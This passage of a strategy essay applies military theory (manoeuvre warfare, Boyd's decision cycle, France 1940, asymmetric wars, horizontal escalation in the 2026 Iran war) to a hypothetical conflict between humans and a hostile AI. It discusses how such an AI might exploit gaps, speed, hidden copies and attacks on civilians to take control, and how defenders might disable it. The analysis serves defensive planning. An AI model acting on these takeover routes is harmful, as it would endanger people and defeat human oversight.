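The advice to attack an enemy's weakness is hard to disagree with, since hardly anyone would recommend attacking strength for its own sake. It is less clear how often an army can find a weakness that matters, and whether the enemy can repair it in time.

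### From a gap to a collapse

The British writer Basil Liddell Hart, who survived a gas attack in the First World War, spent much of his life looking for an alternative to the frontal assaults he had seen there. In what he called the indirect approach, the attacker moves against the enemy's flank, rear or supplies, or does something else unexpected, to throw the enemy off balance before any large battle begins. Classics of Strategy's *Classic Works* (2016) quotes his view that tanks could do this by cutting supply lines, disrupting the enemy's system of command, or causing paralysis through the shock of their sudden appearance far behind the front.

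The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting*, which sets out how the Marines intend to fight, develops similar ideas as manoeuvre warfare. Its opposite is attrition, wearing the enemy down with superior firepower, though all real wars combine the two.

The first step is to find a weak spot, which the Marines call a gap. They call a strong spot a surface. A gap can be a place, a missing ability, or a moment, such as when troops are crossing open ground. Whether something is a gap depends on who is attacking. A forest is a surface to tanks, which can't move freely through it, but a gap to infantry, who can. Similarly, a locked door might stop an AI that has no body but hardly delay a person with a crowbar.

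Most weaknesses aren't worth attacking. The Marines look for a critical vulnerability, the weakness that would do the most damage to the enemy's ability to resist if exploited. Attacking it is usually a way to undermine a source of strength without confronting it directly. For example, an army's tanks may be very hard to destroy, but they all need fuel.

Once through the gap, the attacker has to keep acting faster than the enemy can respond. The theory of tempo comes mainly from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. He divided each side's activity into observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding, and acting. According to Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), he saw that changing quickly gave the same advantage in dogfights of the Korean War, in Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda, and in Germany's defeat of France in 1940.

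Every action changes the situation, so a slow side keeps responding to one that no longer exists. Suppose one side needs four hours to act on a report and the other needs 24. By the time the slower side acts, the faster one has acted six times. The slower side may send its reserves to the wrong place and then lose another day bringing them back.

If this goes on, the enemy's forces stop working together. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* quotes Boyd describing the result, from uncertainty and mistrust to panic and chaos. Many of the enemy's soldiers may still be unhurt and well armed, but nobody can use them effectively.

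The U.S. Marine Corps acknowledges that attacking an enemy's weakness has risks. An enemy can disguise a strong point as a weak one to lure attackers in. No force can keep up a high speed indefinitely, and an attack usually weakens as it advances, until it reaches a "culminating point" where it has to stop and is very vulnerable to a counterattack. An army that manoeuvres badly is also more likely to suffer a catastrophe than one that relies on attrition, where losses tend to be proportional to the risks taken.

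### France in 1940

Germany attacked in the west on May 10, 1940. The Allies had about as many soldiers there as Germany did, and more tanks and artillery. Their commander, the French general Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack to come through Belgium and sent his best armies north to meet it. France had the fortresses of the Maginot Line in the south. The Ardennes, a hilly forest, lay between those armies and the Maginot Line, and weaker French divisions guarded the river Meuse behind it.

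The German attack in the north was strong enough to keep the Allies' attention, but seven of Germany's ten tank divisions went through the Ardennes. French planners regarded the forest and the Meuse river as a strong part of their defences. They thought that an army would need more than a week to get through the forest, bring up its heavy guns and cross the river. The first German tanks reached the Meuse in three days, and troops crossed it at Sedan on May 13, supported by bombers in place of the heavy guns that had not yet arrived.

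That evening a French commander ordered a counterattack, but confused orders and crowded roads delayed it until the next morning. By then German tanks had crossed a newly built bridge and were able to beat the attack back. A larger French armoured force arrived later that day, but its commander spread out the tanks to hold a line instead of attacking. The Germans turned west and reached the Channel coast on May 20, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. More than 300,000 Allied soldiers escaped by sea, mostly without their heavy equipment, and France signed an armistice on June 22.

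The campaign fits Boyd's theory well. German commanders travelled near the front and often made decisions on the spot. French reports had to go up a long chain of command, and orders had to come back down it. Gamelin's headquarters outside Paris had no radio, and orders to hold a line often arrived after the Germans had crossed it.

But the French had several chances to stop the attack. Gamelin had originally kept a strong army in reserve near Reims, within reach of Sedan, but then assigned it to a dash into the Netherlands. When Winston Churchill asked him on May 16 where his reserve was, he answered that there was none. For days, the German vehicles had sat in enormous traffic jams on a few narrow forest roads. Allied pilots saw them, but commanders who expected the main attack elsewhere didn't send the bombers in force. After the breakthrough, the German tanks got so far ahead of their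 infantry that their nervous generals briefly ordered them to stop. On May 21, a British attack near Arras with fewer than 100 tanks alarmed the Germans.

The German plan therefore had a large gap of its own, and it worked because the French were too slow to exploit that gap. Germany used similar methods against the Soviet Union in 1941 and destroyed several armies. But the Soviets had more room to retreat and more troops to call up than the French, and the German offensive ran out of strength outside Moscow that December.

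Defenders who might face an AI can learn more from France's lack of a reserve in 1940 than from its weak defence of the Ardennes. Gamelin couldn't have made every part of the front strong, but he could have kept some forces uncommitted near the middle, under a commander with the authority to use them at once.

### Liddell Hart's count and his critics

Liddell Hart believed history proved his case. Meilinger writes in *Basil H. Liddell Hart* that Liddell Hart reviewed 280 campaigns and found only six in which a direct approach to the enemy's main army had brought success. Meilinger, a retired US Air Force colonel, is sympathetic to the theory but thinks Liddell Hart picked the campaigns to suit it. Liddell Hart also changed what he meant by "indirect". Sometimes the word described a country's choice of where to fight, as when Britain sent Wellington's army to Spain and Portugal, and sometimes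 it described a general's movements within a single battle, such as Napoleon's at Austerlitz. With a definition this loose, nearly any victory has something indirect about it.

Even an unbiased list of victories would not show how often each approach succeeds when tried. If the direct approach had succeeded in six of ten attempts, while the indirect approach had failed in hundreds of campaigns, the direct one would be the better choice. Liddell Hart also had a ready explanation for failures. Britain's 1915 landing at Gallipoli, an attempt to get around the deadlock in France, failed after months of heavy casualties. He thought it would have done far more good if London had given it more support.

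In the early 1980s, reformers wanted NATO to adopt manoeuvre warfare against a possible Soviet invasion. The political scientist John Mearsheimer objected that the idea was too vague to plan with and thought NATO would do better to hold a strong line near the border. Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that breakthroughs depend largely on how well the defenders deploy. If they use cover, spread out, arrange their positions in depth and keep a reserve, even a fast attacker makes slow progress and takes heavy losses. In his view, gaps like the one Germany found at Sedan are mostly the defender's fault.

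Both sides of this argument can cite the war in Ukraine. In September 2022, Ukrainian troops broke through a thinly held part of the Russian front near Kharkiv and retook a large area within about a week. The following summer, Ukraine attacked in the south, where Russia had deep minefields, several prepared lines and reserves behind them, and advanced only a short distance in months of fighting. Biddle thought this contrast was consistent with a century of experience. Other analysts blamed the slow advance on Ukraine's lack of air power, hurried training, or the decision to divide its forces among several attacks.

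Since then, small drones have made it much harder to gather troops for a large attack without the enemy noticing and striking first. Alex Vershinin, a retired US officer, argued in 2024 that a long war between comparable powers depends mainly on which side can replace its losses, and that manoeuvre becomes useful only after attrition has worn the enemy down. The fighting at Kherson in 2022 partly supports this. Ukraine attacked a critical vulnerability, the bridges that supplied Russian troops west of the Dnipro river, and Russia eventually withdrew the troops. But the attacks took months and a great deal of ammunition.

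Biddle's argument is encouraging for human defenders, because they don't need to be as clever or as fast as the attacker to use depth and reserves. A rough equivalent in computer security would be several layers of protection, with spare equipment that isn't connected to any network. The argument is less encouraging if the AI can find flaws in all the layers at once.

### Winning in one domain only

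Most of these examples concern armies looking for weak places on land. A lopsided AI would have the more ambitious aim of winning a conflict in one domain while hardly able to fight in another. Air power is a closer precedent. In 1925, Liddell Hart imagined a war between two industrial countries, one with the better air force and the other with the better army. He saw no reason why the first couldn't paralyse the second within hours or days. Meilinger notes that Liddell Hart moved away from this idea over the next two decades.

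Bombing since then has mostly disappointed its supporters. German bombing didn't make Britain surrender in 1940, and the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 didn't make its government give up the war in the South. The clearest apparent success is NATO's 1999 campaign, after which Serbia withdrew from Kosovo, though Serbia's leaders also faced a possible ground invasion and the loss of Russian support.

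Air power has done better alongside soldiers. Meilinger's favourite examples include Afghanistan in 2001, where the Northern Alliance, a local force opposed to the Taliban, defeated a larger army at Mazar-e-Sharif with help from American aircraft and special forces. Kabul fell a few days later. An AI could try to copy this by using cyberattacks to support a human army that does the physical fighting. But the Taliban took Kabul back in 2021, so a quick collapse doesn't guarantee lasting control.

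This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the strongest form of the best-skill view, in which superiority in one domain is enough by itself. People could often repair what bombers destroyed, and bombing a factory didn't let the attacker use it, whereas an AI that took over a computer system could use that system.

### Weak sides against strong ones

A better test than Liddell Hart's would include the failures and use fixed definitions. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, came closer by listing 197 wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

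His definition of "indirect" differs from Liddell Hart's. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and an indirect one its will to fight. The indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare for a weaker side and what he calls barbarism, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, for a stronger one. The German invasion of France counts as direct because the tanks were there to defeat the French army. The study therefore tests whether a weaker side does better in a different kind of war from the one its opponent is fighting, rather than whether manoeuvre warfare works. That is closer to the question of who chooses the battlefield.

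Arreguín-Toft expected the stronger side to win when both used the same approach, because nothing would blunt its advantage. When the approaches differed, he expected the war to drag on until the stronger side's public or rival leaders forced it to stop. He illustrated this with four parts of the Vietnam War and judged that all four went as the theory predicts.

| Stronger side's strategy | Weaker side's strategy | Expected winner | Example from Vietnam |
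|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Stronger | Battles between regular army units |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weaker | US sweeps in search of guerrillas |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weaker | US bombing of North Vietnam |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Stronger | US programme to kill guerrilla leaders |

Among the wars he could classify, the stronger side won 76% of those in which both sides used the same approach. When the two sides used opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63% of the wars. Those wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7.

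The appendix lists only 22 wars with opposite approaches, and the weaker side won 14 of them. It won 35 of the wars with matching approaches because there were many more of them, so most of the weaker sides that won did so without an opposite approach. These wins include stalemates and unfinished wars, which Arreguín-Toft counted as losses for the stronger side.

The theory also explains little of the rise in weaker sides' victories over time. Arreguin-Toft's later book, also titled *How the Weak Win Wars*, reports that the weaker side's share of victories rose from 12% in 1800–1849 to 51% in 1950–1999. Over roughly the same period, according to the 2001 paper, wars with opposite approaches rose from 6% of the total to 22%. At the average success rates, that shift would have added only six or seven percentage points to the weaker side's share, about a sixth of the actual rise. The weaker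 side also won more often when the approaches matched, with victories in two of the 30 listed wars that began before 1850 and 12 of the 30 that began in 1950 or later. Something else must have helped weaker sides, perhaps better weapons, the growth of nationalism or changing attitudes to conquest.

A more basic problem is that nobody assigned the strategies at random. Arreguín-Toft points out that guerrillas need support from the population and a refuge, such as mountains or a friendly country across the border. People with these advantages are more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, and would probably be harder to defeat whatever they chose. How a war went could also affect its label, because he used the final pair of strategies if they changed during the war. The South African War of 1899–1902 counts as a war with matching approaches because Britain ended up putting Boer civilians in concentration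 camps, which helped it defeat the Boer guerrillas. So when a stronger side adapts and wins, a war that would have counted against the theory can end up supporting it.

Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that the data show only a correlation. The correlation makes it plausible that refusing to fight the opponent's kind of war helps a weak side, but we can't tell from it how much.

Milevski (2014) argues in *Asymmetry Is Strategy, Strategy Is Asymmetry* that guerrillas can choose their battlefields and prevent a stronger enemy from gaining control, but can't force that enemy to give up. They have to wait until it decides to leave. Mao Zedong, Che Guevara and the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap all expected guerrillas to build something like a regular army for the final campaigns. Choosing the battlefield is therefore more useful to a side that only needs to survive than to one that has to take power.

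### How much would speed help an AI?

An AI attacker might go through Boyd's cycle far faster than people, at least in the parts that consist of thinking. Let $d$ be the time that people need to observe, orient themselves and decide, and let $a$ be the time that the action takes. An AI that thinks $s$ times as fast but acts at the same speed completes the cycle faster by a factor of

$$\frac{d+a}{d/s+a}.$$

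Suppose, with invented numbers, that people need 12 hours to decide and another 12 to move trucks into position. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast still has to wait for the trucks, so it needs about 12 hours instead of 24. That makes it about twice as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would barely improve on that. If people still need 12 hours to decide but the action is a computer command that takes one minute, the same AI is about 420 times as fast.

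An AI's speed would give it the greatest advantage in computer networks, where it is also likely to be most skilled. The advantage would be much smaller wherever the AI had to wait for a delivery, a construction crew or a bribed official. Defenders can also add delays. For example, if a bank holds every large transfer for a day, a thief gains little by planning the theft in a second.

They can also decide faster themselves. The U.S. Marine Corps tells junior commanders the purpose of an operation and lets them work out how to achieve it, so they don't need to ask permission when the situation changes. A company could similarly let the engineer on the night shift disconnect a network without waking an executive. This would lead to some unnecessary shutdowns, and an attacker might try to provoke them. But odds chess has shown how much a stronger opponent gains when people have to move quickly,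 and authorizing the engineer in advance would save the defenders some time.

Defenders who understand an attack may still lose if they can't keep up with it. Milevski cites a German general who compared fighting in Italy, while the Allies controlled the air, to playing chess against someone who could move three pieces for each one of his.

The last step, in which the enemy's system breaks down, might work differently against an AI. Much of the French collapse came from fear and from commanders losing touch with their troops. Copies of an AI might not panic. Because they think alike, they might also cooperate with few instructions, which human units can do only after long training together. But they would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a trick that fooled one copy could fool them all. Security teams already set up decoy computers to attract intruders, which disguises a surface as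 a gap. Such deceptions should work best in domains where the AI's judgment is poor, and a fast AI would have less time to notice its error before acting on it.

An AI's attack could have a culminating point too. The AI could run out of stolen passwords and secret software flaws, because defenders can block many of them once they have seen them used.

Arreguín-Toft's results are harder to apply because they depend on the stronger side losing patience. A government hunting for hidden copies of an AI that might kill its citizens would have much more reason to continue than the United States had in Vietnam. If the AI had already taken power and people were the guerrillas, it would have no voters to tire of the war. It might also be willing to attack civilians, which is how a stronger side defeats guerrillas in Arreguín-Toft's theory.

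## Does widening a conflict help the side that is losing it?

The guerrillas in Arreguín-Toft's study changed how they fought. A losing side can also change where it fights, by attacking somewhere new or drawing more countries into the conflict. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn distinguished this from fighting harder in the same place. Strategists now call widening a conflict horizontal escalation. Vertical escalation means intensifying it with more force, deadlier weapons or more sensitive targets. If two countries are fighting over an island with rifles, sending in bombers is vertical escalation and attacking a second island is horizontal.

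A cross-domain response answers an action in one domain with an action in another, such as responding to a cyberattack with an arrest. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, point out that countries did this for thousands of years before it had a name. In 1940 the Royal Navy stood between the German army and Britain. Germany tried to get around it by defeating the British air force, failed, and later turned to submarines. When a threat works in one domain, the opponent has a reason to look for a way around it in another.

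A side that widens a conflict may want to coerce its opponent or to disable it. Coercion means causing or threatening enough pain that the opponent chooses to stop. Disabling means taking away its ability to continue, whatever it prefers. *Horizontal Escalation* (Fitzsimmons, 2019) cites the historian Lawrence Freedman's argument that denying an opponent its goal is more reliable than punishing it, because an opponent under punishment still decides how much more it will take. Most plans for horizontal escalation have relied on coercion, which is a serious drawback if the opponent is an AI.

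### Answering an invasion of Iran in Cuba

In 1979 a revolution in Iran overthrew a government friendly to the United States, and the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan. American officials worried that Soviet troops might move into Iran next. The Soviet Union could get large forces there much more easily than the United States, so the Americans would be the weaker side in that region.

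Fitzsimmons describes a top-secret Pentagon paper from 1980 on how the United States might respond outside Iran to a Soviet invasion of that country. The paper assessed ten options, including attacks on Cuba, naval blockades and support for rebels in countries allied with the Soviet Union. According to the paper, such a move could help by making the invasion more damaging to the Soviets, by giving the United States something to trade in negotiations, or by forcing the Soviets to divert troops from Iran.

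The officials disagreed about the results. Those who thought a direct defense of Iran was impossible considered the options risky but better than accepting defeat or using nuclear weapons. Those who hoped to defend Iran saw less point in them. Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, objected that the feasible options, such as striking Cuba, wouldn't change what the Soviets did in Iran, and that the options that would, such as a Chinese attack on the Soviet Union, weren't feasible enough to rely on.

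The idea became more popular under President Ronald Reagan. His officials said that the United States should be able to answer a Soviet attack in the Persian Gulf by hitting back in Cuba, Libya, Vietnam or Soviet Asia. The idea most influenced the navy's maritime strategy. American ships could attack Soviet fleets and coasts around the world no matter where a war began, which became one of the arguments for building more ships. Officials stopped mentioning horizontal escalation after a few years, and the Soviets never invaded Iran, so nobody found out whether it would have worked.

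In 1983 the political scientist Joshua Epstein listed four purposes such a move could serve. It could punish the opponent, seize something to trade back later, take something valuable as compensation for the loss, or tie down the opponent's forces and distract its leaders. Like Slocombe, he thought the easy targets would have little effect. He also thought the valuable ones carried the greatest risk of a larger war, and that any such operation would use forces needed in the main fight. To choose a good target, American planners would have to know how much the Soviet leaders valued it, which was hard to judge in peacetime and could change during a war.

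*Second-Area Operations* (Perry, Lorell and Lewis, 1984), a study for the Pentagon by the research organization RAND, looked at how similar moves had turned out in the past. Its most favourable example is the American bombing raid on Tokyo in 1942, which risked only a few aircraft and their crews. Japan responded by trying to push its defences further out into the Pacific, and lost four aircraft carriers at Midway. But the Americans had mainly wanted to raise morale, and hadn't planned on the Japanese mistake that brought most of the benefit. Japan's navy was also already planning to attack Midway before the raid. In other cases, including the Allied failure at the Dardanelles in 1915, defenders took advantage of flaws in the attacker's planning. Perry and colleagues concluded that a country could certainly lose a great deal by trying such a move, and that it wasn't clear one could win a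 major conflict this way.

### Four ways to answer Russia

Fitzsimmons asked whether the idea would work better today. He imagined that Russia had seized territory in the Baltic states, where it could quickly assemble more troops than NATO, and considered four ways for NATO to respond elsewhere. The table summarizes his judgements, which he based on published information about each side's forces. He didn't use a numerical model.

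| NATO's response | Pressure on Russia | Risk of escalation | Cost to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike Russian forces in Syria | Small compared with the stakes in the Baltic | Modest | Low |
| Stop Russian ships and trade at sea | Meaningful but slow, and spread across the whole population | Manageable | Many warships, and help from allies |
| Strike bases in Russia's Far East | Painful, but Russia would probably have expected it | Significant | Ships and missiles needed elsewhere |
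| Invade Crimea | Perhaps enough to change Russia's plans | Highest, including nuclear weapons | About as hard as a counterattack in the Baltic |

More pressure on Russia tends to bring a higher risk of escalation, because a government is most likely to fight back over the things it values most. NATO would consider such pressure only in a very serious crisis, which is also when Russia would be most willing to bear the losses. A government that has decided to invade a NATO country has presumably already accepted that it may lose some ships, trade and distant bases.

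Later events fit this view. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after losing much of its position in Syria in December 2024, when the government it supported there fell. Ukraine tried horizontal escalation in August 2024 by invading Russia's Kursk region, hoping to draw Russian troops away from eastern Ukraine and to hold land to trade. Russia moved some troops to Kursk and brought in North Korean soldiers, but it kept advancing in eastern Ukraine. By the following spring it had retaken most of the land in Kursk, before Ukraine could trade it for anything.

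Fitzsimmons still saw a limited role for horizontal escalation. Before a war, Russia can't be sure that NATO would reject these options, and that uncertainty might help deter an attack. During a crisis, carrying one out could show that NATO was willing to take risks, which would make its threat of a direct counterattack more believable.

### Threats that don't transfer

A new domain may not suit a side's goals, even if the side can do damage there. *Politics by many other means* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2020) compares military domains by how well they serve three purposes: making believable threats, winning battles, and gaining something with little effort through spying or deception.

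They think armies are best at making threats. Soldiers are hard to hide, slow to leave and expensive to keep in the field, so stationing them somewhere shows that a government cares about the place. Even a small force can work as a tripwire, because the deaths of its soldiers would make it hard for the government to stay out of the war. Ships and aircraft are better at winning battles, but they can leave as quickly as they came, which makes a promise to stay and fight less convincing. Cyber operations depend on secrecy, so they are good for spying and deception but poor for threats. If a government reveals a software flaw to prove that it can shut down a power grid, the grid's owners can fix the flaw.

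A threat in one domain therefore can't simply replace a threat in another. A country that withdraws its troops from an ally and promises to defend it with cyberattacks has weakened its guarantee, even if the cyberattacks would do more damage.

The same problem would affect an AI whose main strength is hacking. It might steal a great deal in secret but find it hard to blackmail a government. It could black out a city, and people might then believe it had other attacks ready. But each demonstration would reveal a flaw it had kept secret and help defenders find the AI. Lindsay and Gartzke were generalizing from the behaviour of states, though, and an AI that could find new flaws faster than people fixed them would have less reason to hold any back.

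Lindsay and Gartzke also compare choosing a domain to choosing weapons for a duel. An expert fencer will want swords, but a poor one may choose pistols, which even the odds but make a death more likely. A losing side that widens a war often accepts a similar trade.

### Iran widens a war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026), President Donald Trump said he wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, prevent it from ever getting a nuclear weapon and end its support for armed groups abroad. He also encouraged Iranians to take control of their government. *The End of Managed Escalation in the Gulf* (Mason and Jalkebro, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces had carried out more than 15,000 strikes in 26 of Iran's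 31 provinces by mid-March.

Iran couldn't compete in the air. It fired far more at Arab states around the Persian Gulf, most of which had American bases, than at Israel. A March commentary from the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, cites a count of more than 750 missiles and 2,000 drones, of which about 180 were aimed at Israel. The United Arab Emirates alone faced more than 1,400 drones. Iran began with military bases, moved on to airports, ports and hotels, and then attacked oil and gas facilities.

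Iran also attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil shipments pass. Early data suggested traffic had fallen by about 75%. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel in March and peaked at $126 in April, according to The Irish Times' *Trump warns of ‘massive attack’ if Iran fails to negotiate* (2026).

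Early in the war, the political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Why escalation favours Iran* (2026) that widening the conflict helped Iran. He reasoned that a weaker country doesn't have to defeat a stronger one if it can turn a military contest into a test of political endurance. Iran retaliated within hours, which showed that it could still function without its leader. Hitting many countries gave investors, airlines, voters and foreign governments reasons to want the war to end, and the longer it lasted, the more these groups would disagree with each other.

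Pape's two historical examples support him only partly. In January 1968, North Vietnamese and Vietcong forces attacked more than 100 cities and towns in South Vietnam. They suffered heavy losses, but the attacks damaged American confidence in the war, and North Vietnam eventually won. In 1999, Serbia responded to NATO's bombing by driving huge numbers of Albanians out of Kosovo. This strained NATO, but Serbia still gave in after 78 days. Both campaigns took place on land the two sides were already fighting over, so they are loose examples of horizontal escalation.

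The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed Iran's attacks as reckless flailing. A more serious objection was that Iran was making new enemies. The Stimson Center acknowledged that Gulf leaders were angry, but expected them to press for an end to the fighting because Iran's government was fighting for its survival and they were not. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, May 15, 2026* (2026) described the United Arab Emirates as more assertive towards Iran and increasingly close to Israel. Sources told Reuters that Saudi Arabia had attacked Iran in retaliation, according to Newswav's *Iran-US war latest* (2026). But Western diplomats said that the Saudis were discussing a possible non-aggression pact with Iran. The attacks seem to have hardened some Gulf governments against Iran and made at least one of them more interested in a deal, perhaps at the same time.

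### From ceasefire to two blockades

The two sides announced a ceasefire on April 7, with the strait due to reopen. Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026) notes that this came shortly before a deadline set by Trump, who had threatened to bomb Iran's energy infrastructure if it kept the strait closed. Both countries were under pressure, so the timing doesn't show whose threats had worked.

Less than a week later, Trump announced a blockade of his own. In the Colonel Blotto models, only the weaker side opens new fronts, and it does so to stretch a stronger opponent. The United States was the stronger side and acted for a different reason. Iran had moved the war to shipping, but it depends on the sea for its own oil exports, and the US Navy is far stronger there.

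In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records how this effort failed. After an alleged Iranian drone attack on a commercial ship, the United States struck Iran on June 26, and Iran fired at American bases two days later. In July, Trump declared the ceasefire over and Iran stopped carrying out its obligations. The 60 days ended on August 17 without a settlement, and Trump announced further economic measures against Iran. Pape (2026), in *IRAN’S STRATEGY FOR THE U.S. MIDTERMS*, wrote that Iran had survived and was moving "from survival to leverage". According to Fortune's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026), Iran was also trying to set rules for the strait. It wanted commercial ships to follow designated routes and military ships to stay out.

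By early December, Iran and the United States were blockading each other. The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer*, citing officials who spoke to *The New York Times*, reported that Iranian drones and missiles had hit at least 15 commercial ships under American protection since mid-November. American air strikes on the Iranian coast hadn't stopped the attacks. The United States had lost 69 drones since February, including about a quarter of its Reapers, which cost at least $20 million each. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the American blockade had turned back or redirected 163 ships. The US commander in the region said that more than 4,000 commercial ships had crossed the strait safely under American protection in recent months. Before the war, about that many crossed in little more than a month.

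### How much did widening the war help?

Iran gained something to bargain with. Both the April ceasefire and the June agreement included reopening the strait, so Iran was trading back something it had taken after the war began. In Epstein's terms, it had taken a hostage. PressTV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma* (2026) calls the strait the country's most significant lever of pressure. PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster, had every reason to describe the war as going well, but the strait's place in the negotiations supports its claim about the strait.

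It's harder to tell whether this is why the government survived. Takeyh, in *Will Iran Turn Into a Forever War*, argues that attempts to coerce middle-sized countries by gradually increasing military force have repeatedly failed. If so, Iran's government might have survived the bombing even if it had attacked only Israel. CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy* points out that Iran also escalated vertically, so it's hard to separate the effect of attacking more places from the effect of attacking harder.

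The closest comparison is Iran's war with Israel and the United States in June 2025, when Iran kept its response limited. The fighting ended after 12 days, but its opponents attacked again eight months later. Iran widened the war in 2026, which gave it more influence over the terms of peace but led to a much longer conflict. The two wars aren't a fair test, because in 2026 the attackers killed Iran's leader and called for regime change, which left the government with less to lose.

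*The War for the Strait of Hormuz*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, gives estimates of 3,375 to 7,650 people killed in Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that up to 3.2 million had to leave their homes and that 13 American service members had been killed by September. Most of the Iranian deaths and displacement came from the bombing and would probably have happened even if Iran had not widened the war, but the United States imposed its blockade in direct response to Iran's closure of the strait.

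So far, the war suggests that a losing side can widen a conflict to avoid a quick defeat and gain something to bargain with. It hasn't shown that the same side can force an acceptable peace. Iran had also spent years building up missiles, drones and thousands of mines beside a channel that the whole world needed, and few losing sides have anything comparable.

### What makes a new domain worth entering?

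The Cold War plans and the Iran war suggest similar conditions for widening a conflict successfully. The new domain has to matter to the opponent, and the side that moves there has to be able to act in it and withstand the consequences.

Hormuz mattered to the United States because higher oil prices affected American voters and allies. Cuba would have mattered much less to Soviet leaders deciding whether to keep Iran. An AI would be a harder target than either government, because people may not know what it wants. Epstein worried that Americans couldn't tell what Soviet leaders valued, even though the two countries had studied each other for decades and shared many concerns, such as survival, territory and prestige. An AI might share none of these concerns, and it might not care how many of its copies people delete if one remains.

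If each side tried to coerce the other by widening the conflict, the attacking AI would probably have a much easier time choosing targets than the human defenders would. People write constantly about what they value and fear, so an AI trained on their writing would know that they want their hospitals to work, their savings to be safe and their relatives to stay alive.

The AI might not be able to reach those targets, though. Iran could use mines and missiles when it was losing in the air. An AI that was losing in computer networks would need human helpers or capable robots to open a front in the physical world. If it was nearly as good at persuasion or finance as at hacking, it could widen the conflict into those areas, but an AI with only one strong domain has fewer alternatives than Iran had.

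Human defenders can act in more domains, but they may face Slocombe's problem. Freezing one bank account is easy but might barely hinder an AI. Shutting down a large part of the world's computer networks might stop it, but no single government could order that, and the damage to people would be enormous. The most useful options lie between these extremes.

Widening a conflict also takes time. Fitzsimmons doubted that a blockade would force Russia out of the Baltic states, partly because Russia could strengthen its position there before the pressure took effect. Iran's attacks on shipping had been going on for nine months by December 2026. A method that slow may be a poor choice against an AI that is still improving, even if it is reasonable against a state.

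An AI that attacked neutral countries might persuade some of them to press its main opponents for a settlement, as Iran hoped the Gulf states would do. But countries that had regarded the AI as someone else's problem might instead start sharing their computers, money and experts with the defenders. The mixed response in the Gulf suggests that an attacker can't count on either reaction.

### Coercing an AI or disabling it

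A simple calculation shows why the difference between coercion and disabling matters so much here. Suppose an AI would gain $V$ by taking control and would succeed with probability $p$ if it kept trying. The defenders' pressure does harm $c$ to things the AI cares about. If it gives up, it gets $y$. An AI that weighs these things rationally gives up only if

$$y > pV - c.$$

Suppose $V = 100$ and $p = 0.3$, which are invented values. If people would delete the AI as soon as it surrendered, $y$ is zero, and they have to do more than 30 units of harm to make surrender worthwhile. If they can convincingly offer it something worth 20, just over 10 units is enough. But if the AI doesn't care about anything they can threaten, $c$ is zero however much they destroy, and it will keep trying unless the offer is worth more than 30.

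The offer also has to be believable. PressTV questions whether the United States would honour another agreement with Iran, and an AI might have similar doubts about people who had just caught it trying to overpower them. People would have at least as much reason to doubt the AI's promises, since it might use a truce to make more copies of itself.

Disabling the AI reduces $p$ directly. The defenders don't need to know what it wants, make it an offer or persuade it. It can keep wanting control, and even keep trying to get it, as long as it can't succeed. The defenders do need to know what it depends on, but computers and electricity are easier to identify than an AI's goals. Taking these away could also coerce the AI, because it would need both for almost any goal.

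This makes a cross-domain response more promising against an AI than most of the Cold War plans were against the Soviet Union. Bombing Cuba wouldn't have stopped a Soviet tank in Iran, but physical action can stop a network attack if it removes the machines the attacker is using.

But an attack has to be more thorough to disable an opponent than to hurt it. Mason and Jalkebro sum up the bombing of Iran as "Destruction is not coercion", and the bombing didn't fully disable Iran's missile force either. After weeks of strikes, American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of the missiles. Another third were probably damaged or buried, and many of the launchers could be repaired. Iran needed only a small part of its arsenal to keep threatening ships. An AI with undiscovered copies might need even less to remain a threat.

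## Have police and courts beaten hackers by leaving cyberspace?

Police have spent decades answering computer crimes with court orders, searches and arrests. Their cases are the largest record of defenders responding outside cyberspace to opponents who are strong online and ordinary everywhere else. A hacker may be much better with computers than any detective, but he has a home address, and he usually rents his servers from companies that have to obey court orders. The criminals correspond to the attacking AI, and the police to the human defenders.

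### How a takedown works

A botnet is a network of infected computers that somebody can control together. The computers regularly contact a command server for instructions, usually without their owners noticing. Whoever runs the botnet can use it to steal passwords or flood a website with traffic, or rent it to other criminals, such as ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them.

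A dark market is a shopping site for illegal goods, mostly drugs. Customers reach it through Tor, a system that hides the locations of both the visitor and the server, and pay in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin.

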